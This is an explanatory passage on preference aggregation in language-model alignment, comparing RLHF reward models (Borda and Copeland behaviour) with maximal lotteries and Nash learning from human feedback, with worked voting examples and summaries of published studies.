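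One response is to keep the reward model but make its output reflect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both. They then trained a model on both kinds of data to predict a range of possible scores for each response, and judged responses by a score near the bottom of that range. This reduced the rate to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy at identifying the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Judging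 responses this way gives objectors something close to a veto, which makes sense for dangerous requests but much less for disagreements about length or tone.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who favour B rank it honestly but claim to prefer G to R, the totals become six for B, five for G and four for R, and B wins. Annotators rarely know enough about how others will answer to plan this, but an organised group might.

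### Training on majority labels

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can ignore majorities. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. Each recorded share P(y ≻ z) is then either 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score counts the opponents it beat. If exactly one annotator labels every pair and one response wins all its comparisons, that response gets the highest score. If the labels form a complete ranking, the scores reproduce it.

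This result protects majorities among the labels, which may not match majorities among people. Suppose we pick one of the five people at random for each pair of colours. R always beats G, so it wins both its comparisons whenever the person comparing it with B prefers R, which happens 40 per cent of the time. B, the majority's favourite, wins both its comparisons and gets the top score only 36 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. In OpenAI's published procedure, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the majority label for each pair is that person's preference.

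Xiao and colleagues recognise that the good behaviour is largely a by-product of saving money, and propose a deliberate version for developers who collect several labels per comparison. The developer first takes a majority vote on each pair and then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the winners:

minimise over r: −Σ 1[P(y ≻ z) > 1/2] · log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all ordered pairs.

The bracketed term is 1 if a majority prefers y to z and 0 otherwise. By the same proof as before, the scores now rank responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the colour example, B wins two contests, R one and G none, so B comes first. A Condorcet winner wins every contest and so has the highest score, although a penalty on large scores may again be needed to keep that score finite. More generally, the winner belongs to the Smith set, because each member beats every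 response outside the set and so has more wins than any of them. In the colour example, the set contains only B. The Borda count, by contrast, can choose a response outside the Smith set.

Developers who reduce annotations to majority labels are therefore using the Copeland rule, even if unintentionally. The rule ignores the size of each majority, and that size matters when there is a cycle. The last row of this table uses the earlier population, in which 45 per cent of people share Ana's preferences, 35 per cent share Bob's and 20 per cent share Carla's.

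| Preferences | All labels (Borda) | Majority labels (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, three colours | R | B |
| Ana, Bob and Carla | three-way tie | three-way tie |
| Cycle with 45, 35 and 20 per cent | A | three-way tie |

### Ties and training noise

The earlier warning from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, that training noise may pick the winner of a cycle, applies only when scores are tied. The table shows that standard RLHF does not always produce ties. When the three types are unequal, the Borda count usually gives the responses different scores. In the last row, A has the best average because it beats B by a wide margin and loses to C by only 55 to 45. A majority would still rather have C, but whichever response is chosen from a cycle, some majority prefers another.

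In a perfectly even cycle, a tie is the only ranking that treats people and responses equally. In Maskin's proof, if we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the population still contains the same three rankings in the same shares. A rule that placed A above B would therefore also have to place B above C and C above A, which no ranking can do. The tie is correct because the preferences favour none of the three.

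Problems arise when training acts on scores that are only approximately tied. If annotators make 1,000 independent comparisons of each pair in an even cycle, chance will typically separate two of the fitted scores by about 0.05. With τ = 0.02, that gap multiplies one response's odds against another by about 11. Real datasets rarely contain nearly that many comparisons of the same two responses.

A stronger KL penalty reduces the effect, but the reference policy's probabilities don't reflect anyone's vote either. A developer could instead look for near-ties and give the tied responses equal probability. That would work for an even cycle, but it would settle the disagreement by lottery, which a single score was supposed to avoid.

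### Reversing a unanimous preference

RLHF respects unanimity when each response's score can be set independently. If everyone prefers one response to another, the first does at least as well against every third response and also wins their direct comparison, so its Borda score is higher. Real reward models cannot set each score independently, because they have to generalise to responses outside the data. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models that score each response by a weighted sum of its fixed numerical features. They prove that fitting the weights by the logistic loss, or by many similar losses, can reverse a preference that everyone shares.

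Their construction works with two features, which we can call detail and courtesy. Suppose 60 per cent of people give detail a weight of 1 and courtesy a weight of 3. The other 40 per cent dislike detail, with a weight of −1, and ignore courtesy. They all compare six responses:

| Response | Detail | Courtesy | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
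| K′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| L′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers M′ to M. The majority likes that it is more courteous, and the minority likes that it is less detailed. But the best-fitting score ranks M′ below M, because its weights are about 0.22 for detail and 0.09 for courtesy. M′ would rank higher only if the weight on courtesy were at least twice the weight on detail. The 14 other comparisons largely determine the weights, and the unanimous one has little influence because M and M′ have similar features.

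Majority labels would fix this example, since the majority's own weights reproduce the majority ranking, but they don't fix the problem in general. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule of this linear kind that uses only the direction of each majority violates unanimity for some population. They design a rule that avoids this failure by considering only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect all unanimous preferences. Among the responses that could come first in such a ranking, the rule picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills the remaining places in the same way. A computer can do this efficiently by solving a series of small optimisation problems.

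The practical danger is hard to judge. Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical, and developers often train the features together with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the failure to richer models, but they also doubt that perfect unanimity is common. The reversed pair in the example differs by only 0.02, though with τ = 0.02 that would still multiply M's odds against M′ by more than two. To apply the repaired rule, developers need to know which preferences are unanimous, and they cannot learn that from a dataset with one label per comparison.

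## The case for the maximal lottery

A reward model has to rank the responses in a majority cycle or declare them tied. A maximal lottery instead uses the majority margins directly to give each response a probability. The first argument for it is that if we draw one response from a maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, a randomly chosen person is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. No single response in a three-way cycle has this property.

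### The margin game

Imagine two players who each name a response to the same prompt without seeing the other's choice. The first player receives the majority margin of their own response over the other player's, and the second player pays it. If the margin is negative, the money goes the other way. With the preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla, the first player receives:

| First player names | Second player names A | Second player names B | Second player names C |
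|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

This game is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of one third. A player who always names the same response loses to an opponent who notices the pattern, but naming each response with probability one third gives an expected payoff of zero against any opponent.

For the general case, write m(y, z) for the majority margin of y over z. If the players draw their responses from lotteries p and q, the first player's expected payoff is

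m(p, q) = Σ p(y) · q(z) · m(y, z), summed over all pairs of responses.

The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same options and swapping their lotteries only reverses the sign of the payoff. Thus m(p, q) = −m(q, p), and in particular m(p, p) = 0.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v. The first player has a lottery that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v against any opponent, and the second player has a lottery that holds the first player's expected payoff to at most v. In the margin game, v is zero. The expected payoff is zero whenever both players use the same lottery, so v cannot be positive, because the first player's lottery guarantees at least v even against itself, and v cannot be negative, because the second player's lottery allows at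 most v even against itself.

The first player's secure lottery p therefore satisfies m(p, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q, so p is by definition a maximal lottery. It is also an equilibrium for both players to use p, since neither can gain by switching.

The game is only a way of turning margins into probabilities, and nobody has to play it. A computer can solve it efficiently by linear programming, given a list of responses and all their margins. A language model can produce far too many responses to list, so Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy towards the equilibrium instead.

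The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed this way around Condorcet's paradox in 1965. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), Kreweras used only the direction of each majority, so a win by one vote counted as much as a unanimous one. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984 and named it the maximal lottery. Researchers in several other fields then rediscovered it. Brandt traces the name "von Neumann winner" to 2015 machine-learning research on learning from a stream of comparisons, such as which of two online advertisements a visitor clicks.

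### An unequal cycle

When the margins in a cycle differ, the probabilities usually differ too. In an example from Brandt, a beats b by a margin of 1, b beats c by 1/3, and c beats a by 2/3. The maximal lottery gives a probability 1/6, b probability 1/3 and c probability 1/2. To check this, we add up the lottery's expected margin against each response, one column at a time:

| | Against a | Against b | Against c |
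|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a | 1/6 × 0 = 0 | 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 | 1/6 × (−2/3) = −1/9 |
| Drawing b | 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3 | 1/3 × 0 = 0 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 |
| Drawing c | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1/2 × (−1/3) = −1/6 | 1/2 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any rival lottery is a mixture of a, b and c, so its expected margin against this one is zero as well.

In every cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margins are 1/3 between b and c, 2/3 between c and a, and 1 between a and b. Dividing each by their sum, 2, gives probabilities of 1/6 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/2 for c.

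The rule follows from the zeros in the bottom row. A maximal lottery has no negative totals, and the average of its totals, weighted by its own probabilities, is its margin against itself, which is zero. The total must therefore be zero for every response the lottery uses. It has to use all three, because if it left out a, say, it would have to put all its probability on b, which beats c, and then a would beat it. For the total against a to be zero, b's probability times a's margin over b must equal c's probability times c's margin over a. This fixes the ratio of b's probability to c's, and the other columns fix the remaining ratios. In the game, players are tempted to name a because it beats b by a wide margin, and only c beats a, so c has to come up often.

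Brandt's margins could come from pooled comparisons, but not from people with consistent rankings. Everyone prefers a to b and five-sixths prefer c to a, so if their rankings were consistent, at least five-sixths would prefer c to b. Only a third do. The maximal lottery can be calculated in either case, which is useful because feedback datasets rarely contain anyone's full ranking.

For a cycle that rankings can produce, take the earlier population in which 45 per cent share Ana's preferences, 35 per cent share Bob's and 20 per cent share Carla's. A's margin over B is 0.6, B's over C is 0.3 and C's over A is 0.1, so the lottery gives A 30 per cent, B 10 per cent and C 60 per cent. This is surprising because C is the reply that declines to advise, and 45 per cent of people rank it last. Standard RLHF favours A, which has the best average.

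The lottery ties with a policy of always giving A. It gains 0.1 whenever it draws C and loses 0.6 whenever it draws B, but it draws C six times as often, so the gains and losses cancel out. The lottery's advantage is that no policy beats it, whereas always giving A loses to always giving C. This is valuable to a developer whose model has to face rivals in head-to-head tests, but less obviously so to one who wants to satisfy users on average.

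A population can also reach these probabilities without anyone calculating them. Brandt simulates 3,000 entities, each labelled a, b or c, and all start as a. In 98 per cent of rounds, two random entities meet and the loser takes the winner's label. The chances of winning match the margins in the example. In the other rounds, one entity switches to a random label. Over 300,000 rounds, the average mix approaches the maximal lottery, which corresponds to 500 entities labelled a, 1,000 labelled b and 1,500 labelled c. Similar processes occur in models of competing species and of the spread of opinions. The simulation suggests that a training process could approach the lottery from individual comparisons, without first building a complete table of margins.

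### Which responses get no probability

If there is a Condorcet winner W, the maximal lottery draws it with probability 1. Suppose a lottery sometimes draws something else. If an opponent always names W, they tie when the lottery draws W and win otherwise, so the lottery loses on average and is not maximal. That leaves only the lottery that always draws W, which is maximal because W never loses. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, the maximal lottery always picks blue, the majority's favourite, whereas the Borda count picks red.

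A similar argument shows that a maximal lottery gives no probability to responses outside the Smith set. Suppose a lottery p sometimes draws a response from outside the set. The opponent can use the same lottery but redraw until the result is inside the set. (If p never draws from inside, the opponent can choose any member.) When p draws from inside, its response has the same distribution as the opponent's, so the expected margin is zero. When p draws from outside, it loses, because every member of the Smith set beats every response outside. So p loses on average and is not maximal.

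The lottery can also exclude members of the Smith set. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, imagine 100 delegates who rank four budget proposals:

| | 25 delegates | 20 delegates | 45 delegates | 10 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C | D |
| Second | B | A | A | B |
| Third | C | C | D | C |
| Fourth | D | D | B | A |

A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. D loses heavily to A and C but beats B by 10 votes, so the Smith set contains all four proposals. The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each, C 2/3 and D zero. D would lose to the lottery by 65 votes on average.

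The maximal lottery also gives no probability to a response if everyone prefers some other response to it, because moving that probability to the preferred response would produce a lottery that beats the original. This is an advantage over a reward model that scores fixed features, which can reverse a unanimous preference, as an earlier example showed. The advantage may not hold after training, which only approximates the lottery.

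The number of responses the lottery mixes depends on the preferences. Brandt reports that it mixes half of the options on average if the results of pairwise contests are essentially random. More realistic models of voting produce much less mixing. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which the lottery used fewer than four on average. With only two responses, the lottery gives all the probability to the majority's choice, even if the split is 51 to 49, which is why some researchers would rather share probability among groups.

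### Merging groups and adding variants

A rule could respect Condorcet winners and randomise in cycles without using the margins as they stand. Fishburn's definition allowed a range of transformations, and they lead to different probabilities in Brandt's example:

| What the game pays | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction of the majority only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The margin | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
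| The cube of the margin | 1/36 | 2/9 | 3/4 |

Brandl and colleagues found two requirements that single out the plain margin. One is population-consistency, under which if two separate groups choose the same lottery, the combined group must choose it too. Without this, a developer could change the outcome by collecting votes from subgroups separately and combining the results.

Maximal lotteries meet this requirement because the margins of the combined group are a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that never loses on average in either group cannot lose on average in the combined group.

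Kreweras's version fails population-consistency. Suppose that in one group, 45, 35 and 20 per cent rank the responses as Ana, Bob and Carla do. In a second group of the same size, 45 per cent rank them A, C, B, 35 per cent rank them B, A, C, and 20 per cent rank them C, B, A, which produces a cycle in the opposite direction. Kreweras's version counts only the direction of each majority, so it gives each response a probability of one third in both groups. But in the combined group, A beats both B and C by 62.5 to 37.5 per cent, so A gets probability 1. With the plain margins, the two groups choose different lotteries (B gets 10 per cent in one and 60 per cent in the other), so population-consistency does not apply.

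Composition-consistency concerns variants of a response, meaning responses that sit next to each other in everyone's ranking. Adding variants of a response b must not change the probability of any other existing response. b and its variants must
divide b's original probability in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. Suppose a and b each have probability 1/2, and the rule would choose b two-thirds of the time if the only options were b and a variant b′. With all three available, a must keep 1/2, b must get 1/3 and b′ 1/6.

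According to the theorem, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both requirements. The theorem also makes the milder assumptions that the rule treats all people equally, that small changes in the population do not cause arbitrary jumps, and that ties between lotteries are rare. No rule that chooses responses without probabilities can satisfy both requirements. This matters for the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet. The Borda count is population-consistent but can reject a Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries are population-consistent and always elect Condorcet winners, which no rule without lotteries can do.

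Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend the theorem from shares of a population to finite numbers of voters. They note that a maximal lottery is unique whenever an odd number of people submit strict rankings. With an even number there may be several. For example, if two people submit opposite rankings, every pair of options is tied, so every lottery is maximal. The theorem requires an unlimited supply of possible options. With a finite supply, other rules can satisfy both requirements, although Brandl and Brandt report that the lotteries those rules choose are approximately maximal.

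The theorem gives a good reason to prefer plain margins to the alternatives in the table, but a weaker reason to prefer maximal lotteries to rules of a quite different kind. Random dictatorship, for example, picks a person at random and returns their favourite response. It satisfies population-consistency, and adding variants of one response leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged. It fails composition-consistency only because people whose favourite lies elsewhere have no influence on how probability is divided among the variants. In a second version of the theorem, Brandl and colleagues replace the rule about dividing probability with a requirement that a Condorcet winner be chosen. A developer who doubts that a bare majority should decide everything can therefore reject that requirement and keep the other conditions.

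### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for alignment partly because they are "the only probabilistic voting system that circumvents Arrow's impossibility theorem". The claim relies on the 2017 paper by Brandl and Brandt, which changes Arrow's set-up so that people have preferences over lotteries as well as single responses, and the rule returns a social preference over lotteries.

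The conditions resemble Arrow's. If nobody prefers lottery q to lottery p and somebody prefers p to q, society must prefer p. Society's preferences among the lotteries over any subset of the responses may depend only on people's preferences among those lotteries. The rule must also treat everyone equally, which is a stronger condition than Arrow's exclusion of a dictator. Brandl and Brandt prove that with five or more possible responses, only one rule can meet these conditions. Under this rule, society prefers p to q if a random person is more likely to prefer a response drawn from p to one drawn from q than the reverse. The maximal lotteries are exactly those that no other lottery beats under this rule.

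Unlike Arrow, Brandl and Brandt do not require social preferences to be transitive. The start-up example still produces a social cycle, but because some lottery is always unbeaten, a developer can choose without breaking the cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the maximal lottery as first in a social ranking, which is misleading because the social preference need not be a ranking.

The more important condition is that everyone must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better draw. Suppose somebody asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Response A is correct and thorough, B is correct but brief, and C contains a dangerous mistake. The asker's utilities are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. The asker can have B for certain or a lottery that gives A two-thirds of the time and C one-third. The lottery gives the better draw two times out of three, so the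 condition requires the asker to prefer it. But its expected utility is 0.67, compared with 0.9 for B, and most people would surely take B.

This way of judging lotteries can even make one person's preferences cyclic. Take someone who ranks four responses a, b, c, d, and consider these options:

- p gives c for certain.
- q gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5.
- r gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

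The person prefers p to q, because p gives the better draw 60 per cent of the time. They prefer q to r, by 40 per cent to 36 with the rest tied, and r to p, by 60 per cent to 40. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people showed preferences of this kind, which gives the condition some empirical support. But the experiments don't show that people always choose this way, least of all when one of the draws could harm them.

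Brandl and Brandt also prove that the condition is necessary. Within a broad class of preferences over lotteries, no other way of judging lotteries allows a rule to meet the requirements. If people maximise expected utility instead, Arrow's impossibility applies again, except when each person only sorts responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The rule is then approval voting, which picks the response that the most people find acceptable.

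Maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets Arrow-like conditions when people care about the chance of a better draw but not about how much better it is. Maura-Rivero and colleagues name continuity, convexity and symmetry as assumptions of the theorem, but leave this restriction on preferences among "other technical assumptions". It may be a tolerable simplification when responses differ in tone or length, but it is a poor one when some of them are dangerous.

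### What happens when a response is added

Even for people who judge lotteries in the required way, the probabilities of A and B can depend on a third response. Suppose the chatbot can give only A or B. Ana and Bob prefer A to B, so the maximal lottery always chooses A. If C becomes available, the lottery gives each response a probability of 1/3. A's probability therefore falls from 1 and B's rises from 0, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

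The same thing can happen when all three responses are available throughout. Suppose Ana and Bob first rank them A, B, C, and Carla ranks them B, A, C. A is then the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. Now Bob moves C to the top of his ranking and Carla moves it between B and A, while everyone keeps A and B in the same order. The rankings are now those of the original example, so the lottery again gives each response probability one third.

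This does not contradict the theorem, because its independence condition applies to the social preference, and society prefers A to B by the same margin before and after. But users receive a response drawn from the best lottery, which depends on all the margins.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues define independence in terms of what the rule selects, so maximal lotteries violate their definition in this example. But they report that maximal lotteries satisfy it, based on an experiment with the five-person colour preferences. They trained a small language model to choose between red and blue, and then among red, blue and green. It chose blue almost every time in both cases, whereas a model trained with RLHF switched from blue to red when green was added. Blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green, so this experiment could not have revealed the violation. Their test on the cyclic preferences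 included all three colours but had no two-colour version for comparison.

The failure is a weak objection to maximal lotteries in particular. In an even cycle, any rule that treats people and responses equally must give each response a probability of one third, so A and B are equally likely. To keep them equally likely when C is unavailable, the rule would have to ignore the two-to-one majority for A. Random dictatorship also fails, because it gives A two thirds and B one third when they are the only options, but one third each when C is added.

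Maximal lotteries keep a more limited form of independence. Removing a response that the lottery never uses leaves the lottery maximal, and adding a response can stop a lottery from being maximal only if the new response beats it on average. Green loses to blue, so adding it changes nothing, but C beats A, so adding C can displace the lottery that always gives A. Brandl and colleagues note that Prasanta Pattanaik and Bezalel Peleg derived another impossibility from a stronger requirement of this kind in 1986, so the condition cannot be strengthened much. For a developer, this means that weak responses in the dataset do not harm the ideal lottery, but failing to sample one strong response can change the probabilities of all the others.

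## Training a language model towards a maximal lottery

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses individual comparisons to train a model towards a policy that no other policy beats, so it does not need a full list of responses and margins. Rémi Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), other researchers had already posed the same learning problem, and Munos and colleagues studied a version with a KL penalty.

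### The preference game

NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to the same prompt and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. It does not have to score each response separately, so it can predict two-to-one majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A together.

Two policies, π and π′, then play a version of the margin game. Each produces a response, and π receives P(π ≻ π′), the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers its response to the other one. Both players also pay for moving away from the reference policy:

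max over π, min over π′: P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The rules are the same for both players, so both use the same policy at equilibrium, and the developer only needs to train one model.

To find the equilibrium, suppose first that the opponent never changes. Each response then has a fixed win rate against it, and the best π is the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce with this win rate as the score. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(win rate/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one. A win rate is one half plus half the expected margin, and the constant half disappears in the rescaling. Setting π′ = π gives the condition that Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, use to describe the result:

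π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(m(y, π)/(2τ)) / Z.

Here m(y, π) is the expected margin of y against a response drawn from π, and Z is the rescaling constant. The policy appears on both sides because each response's score is its margin against the model itself. The scores therefore change as the model learns, whereas a reward model's scores stay fixed. Holliday and colleagues report that Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 for their main results. At that setting, if one response's expected margin is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 500.

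At each training step, the developer samples a response from the policy and another from its opponent, uses the preference model to predict which one people would prefer, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make winning responses more likely. If people can compare responses immediately, the developer can record one person's choice as 1 or 0 instead of using the preference model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this avoids any bias from an inaccurate preference model.

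### How the penalty changes the lottery

The equilibrium approaches a maximal lottery as τ shrinks. At equilibrium, no rival policy can do better than one half after penalties. For a rival that always gives the response y, the KL penalty is τ · log(1/π_ref(y)), so the margin by which y can beat the equilibrium policy is at most

2τ · log(1/π_ref(y)).

For a fixed set of responses, this limit falls to zero as τ does, and a policy that no response beats is a maximal lottery. Holliday and colleagues prove a version of this result that also covers profiles with several maximal lotteries.

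Take the earlier population in which 45 per cent share Ana's ranking, 35 per cent share Bob's and 20 per cent share Carla's. If the reference policy gives each response the same probability, the equilibria are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 48% | 15% | 37% |
| τ = 0.01 | 34% | 9% | 57% |
| Maximal lottery | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The most likely response changes from A to C as the penalty weakens. With a strong penalty, the policy stays near the reference policy, so m(y, π) is close to y's average margin against reference responses. The Borda score, which favours A, measures much the same thing. Choosing τ therefore also means choosing between something like the Borda count and something like a maximal lottery.

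The reference policy has a limited effect on the equilibrium when it gives every response a reasonable chance. Suppose the reference policy in an even cycle picks A 98 per cent of the time and B and C one per cent each. With τ = 0.01, the equilibrium gives A 34 per cent, B 24 per cent and C 42 per cent. C gains the most because it beats A.

A much smaller reference probability is a bigger problem because it loosens the limit on y's margin. If π_ref(y) is 10⁻¹⁰ and τ is 0.01, the limit is 0.46, so people could prefer y to the trained model's responses by as much as 73 to 27. Long answers usually have probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰, since a language model calculates an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of all its words.

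### Why self-play can go in circles

The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is to keep training the model to beat its latest version, but this fails when preferences form a cycle. If the model always gives A, the best reply is C. The best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so training returns to where it started.

Smaller steps do not solve the problem by themselves. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every response y by exp(η · m(y, π)), where η is the step size, and then rescales. In an even cycle with three responses, the three margins sum to zero, so the product of the multipliers is one. Rescaling divides each probability by the average multiplier, weighted by the policy's probabilities. That average is at least one, because the exponential function is convex and a policy's expected margin against itself is zero. Each step therefore reduces the product of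 the three probabilities. Since that product is largest when the probabilities are equal, the policy spirals away from the even lottery, which is the maximal lottery in this case.

One remedy is to average the policies from all the steps. A response that often beat the model would have gained probability at every step, and probabilities cannot exceed one, so no response can have won by much for long. After T steps from a starting policy π₁, the margin by which y beats the average policy is at most

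log(1/π₁(y))/(ηT) + η/2.

With three equally likely responses at the start and 20,000 steps of size 0.01, this limit is about 0.01. Swamy and colleagues' self-play method, SPO (2024), relies on such averaging. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) reports that they proved an equal mixture of all the policies SPO produces approximates the equilibrium. To use the mixture directly, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and choose one at random for each answer, which is awkward when each version has billions of parameters.

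The KL penalty is another remedy. It pulls the policy back towards the reference policy at every step, and if the steps are small enough, the policy spirals inward instead of outward. Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, works this way, and they proved that its final policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. The developer then needs to keep only one model, but the penalty shifts the equilibrium away from the maximal lottery.

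Proximal-point methods update the anchor each round, penalising distance from the policy that the previous round produced. This keeps training stable without tying the model to a fixed starting point. If there is no other penalty, the policy and the anchor are the same once training converges, so the penalty no longer shifts the result. Holliday and colleagues cite 2025 work by Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues as an example.

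### Annotators who have no preference

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the game without a penalty has a maximal lottery as its solution, provided that indifference counts as half a win. For any two responses, let p be the share of people who prefer the first, q the share who prefer the second and e the share who are indifferent. These add up to one, so

p + e/2 = 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

The payoff is one half plus half the majority margin. Halving every margin and adding a constant does not change which policies are best, so this game has the same solutions as the margin game.

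Counting a tie as half a win matters even if everybody has a strict preference between different responses, because the two policies sometimes produce the same response. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer A to B and 40 per cent prefer B to A. If the payoff counts only strict preferences, a policy that always gives A scores zero against another that does the same. The best policy then gives A only 40 per cent of the time, although most people prefer it. Munos and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the two win rates in any comparison add up to one, so a response has a win rate of one half against itself.

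In real datasets, annotators who are indifferent between two responses usually still have to choose one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the result still holds if these annotators pick each response equally often, because each response then gets half of their choices. But some people tend to pick whichever response they see first, so developers need to randomise the order of the responses.

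### An experiment with three colours

In the colour experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model without instruction training. For each set of preferences, they generated 2,048 comparisons, each by drawing two colours and one person at random and recording which colour that person ranked higher.

One copy of the model served as a reward model. A second copy learned from the reward model's scores using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. The third copy learned using SPO, which samples several answers and rewards each by the average share of people who prefer it to the others. The first two rows of the table use the five people from the earlier colour example, three of whom rank blue first.

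| Preferences | RLHF with PPO | Self-play with SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Five people; red, blue and green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| Same people; red and blue only | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Even cycle; three colours | Green always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory, but the experiment made the task very easy. The self-play model needed no preference model, because the program looked up the share of people who preferred each colour in the dataset, and there was no KL penalty. To keep the model trying all the colours, Maura-Rivero and colleagues filled 10 per cent of each batch with randomly chosen colours and increased a bonus for varied answers. Both measures push the model towards equal probabilities, which happen to be correct for an even cycle. An uneven cycle, such as the one from the 45, 35 and 20 per cent population,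 would have been a better test, because equal probabilities would be clearly wrong.

The model also learned only one prompt with three permitted answers at a time, so the experiment doesn't test whether training on some responses leads to the right probabilities for others. The two-colour test used a different prompt, so adding green changed the instructions as well as the options. The experiment shows that self-play can find a known answer in a tiny game, which was worth checking but is much simpler than training a chatbot.

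Two studies summarised by Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that NLHF works on ordinary text. Both trained models to write summaries and used another language model as the judge. Munos and colleagues found that preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, and that Nash-MD beat their RLHF baseline. Calandriello and colleagues' results favoured a related method called Online IPO. Better average results on summaries are a good reason to use these methods, but they do not show whether the trained policy was close to a maximal lottery.

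### When the preference model is wrong

Developers do not know the true majorities, so they play the game with a preference model's estimates. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, examine how much this matters by replacing the win rate t with a payoff f(t). They assume that no majority is exactly tied and leave out the KL penalty. If f is continuous, the solution has these properties for every set of majorities exactly when f meets the matching condition:

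| Property of the solution | Condition on f |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | f(t) ≥ f(1/2) when t > 1/2, and f(t) < f(1/2) when t < 1/2 |
| Also mixes responses if there is no Condorcet winner | f(t) + f(1 − t) ≥ 2f(1/2) for all t, and f(t) < f(1/2) when t < 1/2 |
| Uses only responses in the Smith set | f(t) + f(1 − t) = 2f(1/2) for all t, and f(t) < f(1/2) when t < 1/2 |

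The condition in the top row is sufficient for the same reason that a maximal lottery always gives the Condorcet winner, because that winner never earns less than a tie and any other policy sometimes loses to it. Under the condition in the bottom row, the payoff for a win is exactly as far above the payoff for a tie as the payoff for the corresponding loss is below it. The game is then symmetric, like the margin game, so its solution, like a maximal lottery, gives probability only to responses in the Smith set.

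Many payoffs satisfy all three conditions. One is the log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), which equals the difference between two scores when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The game then reduces to choosing the response with the highest score, as in RLHF without a penalty. When preferences form a cycle, the game still has a sensible solution. For the 45, 35 and 20 per cent population, that solution gives A 28 per cent, B 9 per cent and C 63 per cent, close to the maximal lottery's 30, 10 and 60. Shi and colleagues also prove that, in general, no smooth payoff can make the equilibrium match a chosen target distribution, which is an obstacle to dividing probability in fixed shares.

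An imperfect preference model also distorts the payoff. According to Shi and colleagues, training still leads to the Condorcet winner if the model correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in every comparison and gives each response an even chance against itself. To keep the policy within the Smith set, the two predicted win rates in each comparison must also add up to one. A developer can ensure this by showing the model each pair in both orders and averaging the predictions for each response.

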